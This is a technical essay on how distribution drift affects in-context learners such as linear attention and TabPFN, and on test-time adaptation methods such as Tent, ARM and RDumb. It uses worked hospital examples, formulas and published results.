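Drift is a change in the input distribution over time. In the simplest case, the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital might see more patients with a pulse of 120, but a pulse of 120 carries the same risk as before.

With an explicit model, drift can separate the queries only from the training data. More can go wrong with an in-context learner because it learns from both pretraining data, which may be other people's or purely synthetic, and context examples supplied by the user. The queries arrive later than both, so there are three input distributions, which drift can separate in different ways.

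Suppose a hospital supplies last year's patients as context examples and never changes them. As its patients age, the queries move away from the examples. If the hospital instead replaces the examples every month, examples and queries stay together, but both move away from the pretraining data. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) derives exactly what one very small transformer does. For that model, replacing the examples is riskier than keeping them, although it sounds safer.

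They distinguish three shifts. In a task shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes in the prompt is unlike those in pretraining. In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the context examples. In a covariate shift, the inputs of the context examples come from a different distribution than the inputs in pretraining. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of covariate shift, which covers any change in the inputs.)

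### What a trained attention layer computes

Each pretraining prompt is a small regression problem with $N$ examples. The inputs $x_i$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how much each input feature varies and how the features vary together. The outcomes are $y_i=w^\top x_i$, where the coefficients $w$ change from prompt to prompt. The layer has to predict $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ for a new input $x_{\text{query}}$. It must estimate $w$ from each prompt's examples, but $\Lambda$ is the same in every prompt, so the layer can learn it once and store it in its weights.

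The layer compares the query with each example and computes a score $x_i^\top A\,x_{\text{query}}$, where $A$ is a matrix of learned weights. It multiplies each known outcome by its score and averages over the $M$ examples in the prompt:

$$\hat y_{\text{query}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\left(x_i^\top A\,x_{\text{query}}\right)$$

This is again a weighted sum of known outcomes. Ordinary attention also passes the scores through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues leave it out, which keeps the mathematics manageable. They prove that, from a suitable starting point, training takes $A$ to $\Gamma^{-1}$, where

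$$\Gamma=\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I$$

and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y_{\text{query}}=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_ix_i\right)$$

With a single input of variance $\lambda$, it is easy to see where $\Gamma$ comes from. $A$ is then just a number $a$, and the average of $y_ix_i$ is $wS$, where $S$ is the average of $x_i^2$ in the prompt. The layer predicts $aS$ times the right answer, so training looks for the $a$ that minimises the expected value of $(aS-1)^2$:

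$$a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2+2\lambda^2/N}=\frac{1}{\lambda(1+2/N)}$$

That is $1/\Gamma$ for one input. It is slightly less than $1/\lambda$ because $S$ varies by chance from prompt to prompt, and a little shrinkage reduces the error when $S$ is large. For long pretraining prompts, this shrinkage becomes negligible and $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives almost the same formula:

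$$\hat y_{\text{LS}}=x_{\text{query}}^\top\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}x_ix_i^\top\right)^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_ix_i\right)$$

The difference is in the middle matrix. Least squares computes it from the examples in the prompt, while the trained layer uses a fixed one left over from pretraining. If we substitute $y_i=x_i^\top w$ and supply many examples with covariance $\Lambda'$, the layer's prediction approaches

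$$\hat y_{\text{query}}\approx x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'\,w$$

When the examples have the same covariance as the pretraining data, $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'$ cancels and the answer is right.

The layer handles task shifts well because this calculation is the same for every $w$. Random noise in the outcomes averages out. If the true relation is curved, the layer approximates the best straight-line fit, as long as the queries come from the same distribution as the examples. A small error remains however many examples the user supplies, because $\Gamma$ is not quite equal to $\Lambda$. For example, with one input variable and pretraining prompts of 20 examples, predictions stay about 9% too small.

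Query shifts are also mostly harmless. The query isn't used to estimate $w$, so a patient far outside the range of the examples gets the right prediction if the relation is a straight line. But the examples have to contain the relevant information. If every context patient is average in age, no method could learn the effect of age from them, and the layer gives age no weight, even when predicting for a 90-year-old.

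### When the examples themselves drift

Covariate shift breaks the cancellation. Suppose there is one input with variance 1 in pretraining, the true coefficient is 0.5, and two context examples lie at equal distances on either side of zero. The pretraining prompts are long, so $\Gamma$ is 1.

| Inputs of the two examples | Query input | Right answer | Linear attention | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
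| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In the third row the examples have variance 4. Their outcomes are −1 and 1, so the average of $y_ix_i$ is 2, and the layer multiplies this by the query input to get 4, which is four times too large. Least squares gets the correct value, 1, because it divides by the examples' own variance. The layer is right in the second row, which has the same query but the old examples. In general, multiplying the inputs by $c$ multiplies the layer's predictions by $c^2$ relative to the truth.

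A drift in the mean causes similar errors, because the layer's formula contains the mean square of the inputs, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. If the variance stays at 1 but the mean rises from 0 to 1, the mean square doubles and so do the predictions.

With one input, this error would not affect the AUROC, because multiplying every score by four does not change the ranking. With several inputs, it would affect the AUROC because it can change the ranking. If the variance of pulse quadruples while that of age stays the same, pulse counts for four times as much as it should while age counts for the right amount, so patients are ranked in the wrong order.

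Standardising the inputs within each prompt would fix all of these examples, but it can't fix a change in how inputs vary together. Suppose age and blood pressure each have variance 1 and were uncorrelated in pretraining, but now have a correlation of 0.5. If only age affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1, the layer still gives blood pressure a coefficient of 0.5, because older patients now tend to have higher blood pressure and the stored matrix does not correct for that.

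The obvious fix is to pretrain on prompts with many different covariances. Zhang and colleagues prove that this doesn't rescue the single layer. It still has only one fixed matrix, so it settles on a compromise. For long prompts and one input whose variance $\lambda$ changes from prompt to prompt, the stored factor is

$$a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}$$

If $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, this equals 2/6, so predictions average a third of the right size. They are exactly right only in prompts where the variance is 3, three times the average. Training settles on this scaling because high-variance prompts produce the biggest errors and dominate the loss. The layer's squared error is still two thirds lower than that of always predicting zero, but least squares would reduce the error to zero.

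### How far this carries over to larger models

One linear layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. A full transformer has many layers, so it could in principle repeat the step until it has corrected for the covariance of the examples. This gave reason to hope that larger models would avoid the problem, and they partly do.

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on regression problems with 20 inputs. Models trained on only one covariance still predicted well on random new ones when the variances were moderate, which the single layer could not do. They failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Models pretrained on varied covariances did better at those scales, but were still less accurate than least squares at nine times the variance. Error also rose sharply when a prompt contained more examples than any pretraining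 prompt, probably because pretraining had never updated the model's markers for those later positions.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that transformers withstood mild shifts better than a simpler kind of network, but that in-context learning weakened in both under severe shifts. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that trained transformers store the covariance of their training inputs in their weights. This shortcut brings them close to the best possible accuracy on familiar data but can reduce their accuracy on other data.

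Larger models handle task shift worse than the simple theory predicts. The linear layer tolerates any task shift. If all the outcomes in a prompt are ten times larger, so is its prediction. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested task shift on 12-layer transformers trained to fit polynomials, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. At test time they kept the inputs in the same range and widened the range of the coefficients. The table below gives the mean squared errors for straight lines, with a calculated reference point in the last column.

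| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.4 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 | 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.002 | 44 |

The transformer is nearly perfect within the training range. Doubling the range multiplies its error by more than 4,000, and at ten times the range it is not much better than predicting zero. Least squares stays exact at every range because the examples determine the line completely.

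Naim and colleagues trace this failure to two features of the architecture. Standard transformers normalise the last internal representation before computing a prediction from it, which caps the size of any prediction. Attention can also concentrate on a few examples, so that the model ignores most of the evidence in the prompt. Normalisation is not the only cause, because a model trained without it at the final step still failed as the coefficients grew. Longer training, wider training ranges and rescaling the outcomes within each prompt changed the size of the errors but not the pattern. In a test with ten inputs, modelled on the synthetic data used to train TabPFN, errors also grew when the inputs spread beyond their training range.

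None of these experiments used a commercial language model. The pretraining data for such a model contains numbers on many scales, so no single $\Lambda$ describes it, and there is no reason to expect the model's answers to be off by exactly $c^2$. Good predictions on familiar inputs don't show that a model has learned a general method like least squares, because a method tuned to the pretraining data does just as well on them. This weaker conclusion is more likely to apply to commercial models.

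### Choosing examples that resemble the queries

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, known generally as prior-fitted networks (PFNs), have a further weakness. *When to Trust a PFN* points out that their synthetic pretraining draws context examples and queries from the same process, so they are never trained on a query shift. In the paper's most extreme test, TabPFN predicted forest types from terrain data. Its accuracy was 90.4% at 2,000 to 2,500 metres, where its context examples came from, but 6.9% above 3,000 metres. Different trees grow at the higher elevations, so more than the inputs changed, and any model with only lower-elevation examples would have struggled.

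Query shifts look harmless in the linear theory only because the true relation is a straight line, so a line fitted to any range of the covariates is right everywhere. Real relations are curved. If risk climbs steeply after 80, a line fitted to patients in their fifties will be wrong for a patient of 90, and the few context patients in their eighties are more useful for predicting that patient's risk than the rest.

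Heredge, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *CRUMB*, developed a way to pick such examples automatically. Their method first sorts the waiting queries into clusters, 20 by default. For each cluster it then builds up a set of past cases whose inputs are distributed as much like the cluster's as possible, and gives the model only those cases as context examples. To measure the mismatch between the queries $P$ and the selected cases $Q$, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy,

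$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,z)]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')]$$

where $x,x'$ are queries, $z,z'$ are selected cases, and $\kappa$ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two cases get further apart. The middle term rewards cases close to the queries. The last one penalises cases that duplicate each other, so the selection covers the whole cluster and not just its centre.

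To test this under drift, Heredge and colleagues ordered the cases in each dataset along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The context examples always came from the lower half. The queries came from a window that started on the lower half and slid upwards until it covered only the upper half. For comparison, they used MICP, an earlier method that clusters the past cases and assigns each query to the nearest cluster.

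| Drift | Accuracy with CRUMB | Accuracy with MICP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 74.6% | 4.9 |
| Half-way | 78.8% | 66.3% | 12.5 |
| No overlap | 69.9% | 52.8% | 17.1 |

Halfway through the drift, CRUMB has lost less than a point. MICP has lost more than eight, because its clusters reflect where the old cases were, not where the queries are now. Once the queries no longer overlap with the old cases, CRUMB also drops, by more than nine points, because it can only pick the nearest old cases.

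The drift test compared CRUMB, which matches examples to the queries, only with MICP. CRUMB's advantage over MICP grew as drift increased, but the test does not show whether CRUMB would also beat giving the model every past case. Without drift, using every case ranked first on a benchmark of 51 datasets, ahead of CRUMB, which is mainly meant to save computation when there are too many cases to fit. CRUMB also needs a batch of queries in advance, so a hospital that scores patients one at a time as they arrive would have to use a variant that may lose much of the benefit.

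Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested query shift more directly in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*. They gave four tabular foundation models clean context examples and altered only the queries. The models had to diagnose diseases such as cirrhosis and diabetes from the relative abundance of several hundred species of gut bacteria. The researchers left the species that best predicted the disease unchanged. In the linear theory, changing inputs that don't matter would have no effect, because their coefficients are zero.

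Filling in zeros with plausible abundances did the most harm, lowering the AUROC of one model, TabDPT, by up to 32.1 points. Random forests and XGBoost, two older methods based on decision trees, were considerably more robust. Making the queries sparser raised TabDPT's AUROC by up to 19.7 points. Perciballi and colleagues suggest that TabDPT's pretraining data contained many zeros, so its attention matches sparse queries to the right examples but fails on dense ones. This explanation is fairly convincing because it accounts for both changes. If it is right, the pretraining data affect how well a model handles a query shift, even though the context examples are all clean and local.

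The claim that the altered species didn't matter is weaker. The procedure for choosing the protected species removed them one at a time until a random forest's AUROC had fallen by about 3 points. A forest without any of the protected species was still nearly as good, so the other species carried much of the same information. Damage to useful inputs probably caused some of the loss, but it doesn't explain why the tree-based methods lost so much less on the same queries.

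### When more examples make things worse

In the cases so far, the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed fixed. Over a long enough period, that relation usually changes too, and old context examples can then be worse than none. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out when this happens for ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero.

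Call the coefficients in the examples $\beta$ and the coefficients that hold for the queries $\tilde\beta$. Two numbers describe the change: $\kappa=\|\tilde\beta\|/\|\beta\|$ measures how much the effects have grown or shrunk, and $\cos\theta$ measures how well their directions agree (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With no examples the model predicts zero, and with unlimited examples it learns $\beta$ exactly. The expected squared errors are

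$$R_{\text{none}}=\kappa^2\|\beta\|^2,\qquad R_{\text{unlimited}}=\left(1-2\kappa\cos\theta+\kappa^2\right)\|\beta\|^2$$

Unlimited examples are better only if $1-2\kappa\cos\theta<0$, which means

$$\kappa\cos\theta>\tfrac12$$

Nguyen and colleagues show that with the right ridge penalty, the error moves steadily from one value to the other, so below this threshold every additional example increases it. Noise in the data doesn't affect the threshold.

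Suppose each point on a severity scale used to add one day to a hospital stay, and a new treatment has cut that to 0.4 days. A model that has learned the old effect perfectly has an expected squared error of $(1-0.4)^2=0.36$, while a model that ignores severity has one of $0.4^2=0.16$. If the treatment had cut the effect only to 0.6 days, the two errors would swap and the old examples would still help. When the vector of effects keeps its length but changes direction, the old examples help only if the angle between the old and new vectors is less than 60 degrees.

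The pattern is less simple when some inputs vary much more than others. A model needs many examples to learn the effect of an input that varies little. If only that effect has changed, the first examples help because they teach the model about the other inputs, but later ones hurt because they teach it the outdated effect. A hospital could find that 50 past patients in the prompt work better than 500. Transformers trained to solve regression problems in context behaved much as the theory predicts. Longer prompts improved their predictions when the change was weak and could worsen them when it was strong.

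A hospital rarely has to choose between old examples and no examples, which is the comparison the threshold makes. More often it has to decide whether to keep several years of records or only the latest ones. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) compared these two options using ordinary TabPFN, with later periods as the test. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Keeping only the last period raised the score from 0.467 to 0.574 on artificial problems with strong drift, but lowered it from 0.668 to 0.637 on ten real datasets. The drift in the real data was apparently mild enough that old cases helped more than they hurt.

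### Training a model to expect drift

Helli and colleagues mainly aimed to avoid this choice by having the model learn how the relation changes. If the effect of severity was 1.0 in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the third, a good forecaster would use about 0.4 in the fourth. An ordinary in-context learner tends to use some average of the first three values.

TabPFN learns from millions of synthetic datasets, each generated by a random structural causal model, a network of variables in which each depends on others through weighted links. In ordinary pretraining, the link weights stay fixed within a dataset. For Drift-Resilient TabPFN, Helli and colleagues divided each dataset into time periods and let some link weights change between them. A second random causal model takes the period as input and determines the changes, so they can be gradual, nonlinear and correlated with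 each other. The transformer receives the earlier periods with their outcomes, and the date of every case, and learns to predict outcomes in later periods. After training on about 30 million such datasets, it can pick up a trend from dated context examples and extend it without updating its own weights.

On 18 test datasets, the new model averaged 74.4% accuracy in later periods, against 68.8% for the strongest baseline. Most of that gain comes from the eight artificial problems, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the ten real datasets it rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.822 against 0.820. The new model's stated probabilities were more trustworthy on the real data, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.2 points against 8.3. It was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN on new cases from the same period as its examples (81.4%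 against 82.2%), a loss worth accepting if the data are going to drift.

In 2026, *When to Trust a PFN* retested the model on 14 datasets, one of them in two versions, as part of its work on CALD, a detector of harmful shifts. The model's accuracy on the shifted data was on average 1.4 points lower than ordinary TabPFN's, and 2.2 points lower in the eight cases where the shift had clearly harmed ordinary TabPFN. The largest losses were 8.0 points on a move from photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 7.8 points on a re-collected set of small images. The paper concludes that adapting a model in this way can't replace a warning system.

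That conclusion is reasonable, but the retest provides little evidence about drift. A shift from photographs to sketches doesn't happen over time, so a model that looks for trends over time has nothing to extend and may well find a trend that isn't there. Half of the datasets consist of images or text that another network had converted into numbers. On the seven ordinary tabular datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points, but only because it rose by 3.8 on the forest data. On the other six, it fell by about 0.3 points on average. Only one dataset, of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls, was split by date. Its context examples come from the summer of 2008 and its queries from the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The drift-resilient model gained 0.1 points on it. A sudden financial crisis is not a smooth trend, so this is a hard case for the method, but sudden change is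 also a common kind of drift. A hospital considering the model would learn more by hiding the outcomes from its own last few months and checking which version of TabPFN predicts them better.

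## Models that update themselves on deployment data

In test-time adaptation, a model updates its weights or stored statistics on the unlabelled inputs it receives in deployment, whereas an in-context learner adapts to labelled examples without changing its weights. In the notation $f(x;\theta(c))$, the context $c$ for test-time adaptation is a batch of recent inputs.

Updating a model on unlabelled inputs is attractive when outcomes arrive late or never. A hospital may need weeks to find out which patients deteriorated, but it has their pulse readings at once. However, unlabelled inputs can show that something has changed without showing whether the predictions are still right.

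### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest method works on networks with batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each internal feature $x$:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. An ordinary network keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its training data, while an adaptive one recomputes them from each batch. Turney's rescaling of engine readings was similar, but it needed past data to predict the mean and spread in each kind of weather.

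Suppose a brightness feature had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in training, and a new scanner adds 40 to its value in every image. A typical new image then gets a normalised value of 2 under the training statistics, as if it were unusually bright. If the model instead uses statistics from a batch of new images, the mean is 140 and the typical image gets a value of 0.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs degraded by noise, blur, fog and the like. At the highest severity, the unadapted network got 40.8% of the images wrong, and re-estimating the statistics cut that to 17.3%.

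### Making the model more confident

Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the weights. It does so to make the predictions more confident, and measures their uncertainty by the entropy

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for 90% against 10%, and 0 for certainty. After predicting each batch, Tent takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy, and the change affects the next batch. The rationale is that confident predictions are more often right. Tent lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, a similar test with 1,000 classes, it reached 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimated statistics alone.

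Nothing in the entropy refers to the true outcome, so a confident error can reinforce itself. Suppose a model gives two patients risks of 80% and 45%, and both will in fact be fine. The only thing the model can adjust is a shift $b$, which it adds to every patient's log-odds $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The derivative of a patient's entropy with respect to $b$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so a step that lowers the total entropy, with a learning rate of 1, is

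$$b\leftarrow b+\sum_i z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first patient contributes $1.386\times0.16=0.222$ and the second $-0.201\times0.2475=-0.050$. The sum is positive, so both risks go up.

| Updates | Risk for patient 1 | Risk for patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 45% |
| 1 | 83% | 49% |
| 2 | 86% | 55% |
| 3 | 89% | 61% |

The confident error has more than four times as much influence on the update as the correct but hesitant prediction. After two updates the hesitant prediction is wrong too, and from then on both push the shared parameter in the same direction. More updates would move both predicted risks towards 100%, where the entropy is almost zero. Wang and colleagues knew that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution of this kind. They try to prevent it by optimising shared parameters over whole batches, but in this example the shared parameter spreads the error from one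 prediction to the other.

### Training a model to adapt

Tent works on a network that nobody trained with adaptation in mind. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, instead train the model to make good use of unlabelled batches. Their method, ARM, needs training data sorted into groups, such as the users who wrote a set of characters. In each training step it draws $K$ cases from one group $z$, adapts to their inputs without looking at the labels, and then uses the labels to score the adapted model:

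$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\left(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\right)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

The prediction model $g$ has parameters $\theta$. The adaptation model $h$ has parameters $\phi$ and turns $\theta$ into adapted parameters $\theta'$. Training improves both models. In the simplest version, ARM-BN, $h$ just re-estimates the normalisation statistics. ARM-BN differs from the plain method only in drawing each training batch from a single group.

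A post from Stanford AI Lab explains how unlabelled samples of a person's handwriting can help a model classify an ambiguous character. A looped character might be a "2" or an "a", but if the same person's other 2s have no loops, it is probably an "a". In one such case, the ARM model misclassified an "a" as a "2" after adapting to only two of the user's characters, but classified it correctly after adapting to 50.

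The main test for new contexts used 35 people whose handwriting was absent from training.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adaptation | 62.9% | 80.1% |
| Group DRO, no adaptation | 58.1% | 74.4% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 66.9% | 81.1% |
| ARM-BN | 72.6% | 85.7% |

Most of the gain comes from drawing each training batch from one user. When Zhang, Marklund and colleagues mixed users within the training batches, two other versions of ARM also lost 3 to 8 points on the worst user. Group DRO did worse than ordinary training here, which fits the earlier point that its guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the training data.

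This is good evidence that a model can learn to adapt to unseen people, but the test was favourable because there were many training users and every test batch came from one person. ARM also depends on a link between the inputs and the way outcomes relate to them. If two hospitals have identical-looking patients but different discharge rules, the model can't tell from an unlabelled batch which rule applies.

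### What adaptation assumes about the batch

These methods work best when each batch comes from one context, the class proportions are roughly stable, and the model's more confident predictions are more likely to be correct. Context shift can break any of these conditions.

Normalising with the test batch's own statistics can fail when the batch mixes images from different scanners. If half of the images come from the old scanner and half from the new one, the brightness feature has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of about 28. A typical image then gets a normalised value of −0.7 if it came from the old scanner and 0.7 if it came from the new one, when both should be 0. With the training statistics the values would have been 0 and 2, so adaptation has moved the new scanner's values closer to 0 and the old scanner's further away. The same image would also get a different value in a batch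 with a different mix.

A new subpopulation can change the class proportions. Jhawar and Wang (2026) analyse a simple model of this in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* Suppose a blood test averages −1 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the two groups are equally common, the best threshold is 0 and the error is 15.9%. An adaptive version moves the threshold to the mean of the latest batch, which we assume is large. The mean may rise to 0.6 because all the laboratory's readings have gone up, or because the hospital has taken on a ward where 80% of patients are sick.

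| Cause of the new mean | Error with the old threshold | Error with the adapted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All readings rise by 0.6 | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Sick patients rise from 50% to 80% | 15.9% | 28.7% |

In the second case the best threshold is about −0.7, because a borderline reading is now more likely to come from a sick patient, but adaptation moves the threshold the wrong way. Class proportions often change in practice, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of adaptation methods on many types of shift and found none that could handle all the common ones.

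Even without a real shift, small batches cause trouble when the outcome is rare. If 10% of patients deteriorate, a batch of 50 will usually contain anywhere from one to nine of them. Jhawar and Wang calculate how large a shift in the readings must be before moving the threshold pays off. For a batch of $n$ cases with equally common classes, it is about

$$\delta_c(n)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}$$

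where the class averages are $-\mu$ and $\mu$. In the blood-test example, that is 0.35 for a batch of 16 and 0.18 for a batch of 64. Below that size, noise in the batch mean does more harm than the shift.

Gradual drift can make a model's confidence a poor guide to whether it is correct. The original blood-test model gives a typical healthy patient, with a reading of −1, a 12% risk of being sick. If readings drift upwards by 0.5 a year, that figure becomes 27% after one year, 50% after two, 73% after three and 88% after four. At first, the new errors are mostly low-confidence predictions near the threshold. By the fourth year the model is confidently wrong about typical healthy patients, and lowering the entropy makes it more confident in the wrong answer. A model that adapts as the readings drift may never reach that point, but one that starts adapting only then is likely to reinforce its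 errors. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, it was wrong on 71.3% of them, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%.

Later methods try to filter out the predictions that would make the model worse. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that EATA skips high-entropy predictions, and that the developers of DeYO then found that low-entropy predictions could be unreliable too.

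The order in which cases arrive can matter as much as which cases they are. Jhawar and Wang arranged the same images either at random or in an order correlated over time, and compared four adaptation methods with leaving the model unchanged. The best of the five options differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on corrupted photographs, and in 33 of 36 pairs on a dataset with natural shifts, such as photographs to drawings. Evidence that ignored the order could not predict these changes. On the second dataset, 11 numbers summarizing how the unadapted model's outputs varied along the stream were enough to choose among the options almost perfectly.

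### Collapse and resetting

Early tests of adaptation were short, so they missed errors that build up slowly. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer one, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run shows a model 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption fades out as another fades in, while the difficulty for an unadapted network stays constant. The paper defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network.

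They also proposed RDumb, a deliberately crude remedy that minimises a filtered version of the entropy and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

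Tent ended up far worse than the unadapted network. Re-estimated statistics never collapsed, because errors can't carry over from one batch to the next. Among the methods with learned updates, only RDumb and EATA, which penalises movement away from the original weights, beat the unadapted network at all three difficulty levels. EATA lost that advantage when Press and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. At medium difficulty it then scored 38.5%, against 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

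Resetting works because this kind of adaptation is fast. Accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined, so resetting every 64,000 images (1,000 batches of 64) loses little. The exact interval hardly matters, since accuracy on separate tuning data was 46.0% with resets every 500 batches and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

Work from 2026 confirms the collapse but finds better remedies. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran ten adaptation methods on CCC, and six did worse than no adaptation at the hard level. One of the six, EATA, scored 0.8%, compared with 8.7% in the original study. Such a large gap for the same method on the same benchmark is a reason to distrust small differences between methods.

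Lim and colleagues reset the model only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have recently been. They also restore just the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to start, and protect weights that mattered earlier. Added to a strong method called ROID, this scored 22.2% at the hard level, compared with 15.4% for regular resets and 12.5% for none. Regular resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy at the other two levels. So the finding that crude resetting rivals everything else no longer holds, although some form of reset still helps. (All of these models still get most of the hard images wrong.)

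Another popular safeguard turns out to be weaker than it looked. Many methods train the adapting model, the student, to agree with a teacher whose weights are a slow average of the student's past weights:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates, but only 0.7% after 5,000. By then the student is learning from its own accumulated errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana et al., 2026) compares this averaged teacher with a frozen one. On CCC, one simple training objective scored 1.6% with the averaged teacher and 27.2% with the frozen one, compared with 16.8% for no adaptation. The two teachers scored nearly the same on a short test, at 27.3% and 28.8%, which is probably why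 the problem went unnoticed.

### Tabular data and language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from images, and it doesn't transfer easily to hospital records. Tent works only on models that gradients can adjust, which rules out the decision-tree methods that do well on tables. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports that carefully trained fixed models, including tree-based ones, hold up well over time. It adds that most adaptive methods for tables are designed for a single shift from an old dataset to a new one, and need data from the new one in advance. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) leaves test-time adaptation out of its experiments because such data may not be available in practice.

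In anomaly detection, a model learns what normal cases look like, so if it adapts to a batch that contains anomalies, it may come to treat them as normal. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes the two earlier adaptation methods for tabular anomaly detection as preliminary, and proposes one that treats apparently normal and apparently anomalous cases differently. Adaptation without labels therefore remains less well tested on tables than on images.

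Language models can update themselves using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next word. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) cites work arguing that entropy is a poor guide to the quality of generated text and that perplexity suits updates better. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) updates the model using the perplexity of the user's input, and reports gains of at least 20% over the original models on tasks that need specialist knowledge.

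This avoids the loop in the two-patient example because the input contains the actual next word, so the model can't reinforce its own guess. But a model that gets better at predicting a doctor's question doesn't necessarily get better at answering it. Some methods also reset the model after every prompt, which prevents both errors and useful updates from carrying over to the next user.

Comparisons between adaptation methods are still unreliable. *The Illusion of Progress?*, a 2025 benchmark of models that link images and text, reports that researchers use inconsistent experimental settings and copy baseline results from one paper to the next.

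### Continuous adaptation or scheduled retraining

The case for adapting continuously is strongest when inputs change quickly and labels never arrive, as with a camera in changing weather. On the easy level of CCC, RDumb gained 15 points over the unadapted network without using labels. Leaving the model alone was the best choice in about half of the 675 deployments that Jhawar and Wang constructed from corrupted photographs. But when the model was always left alone, accuracy was 5.0 points lower on average than with the best choice in each deployment.

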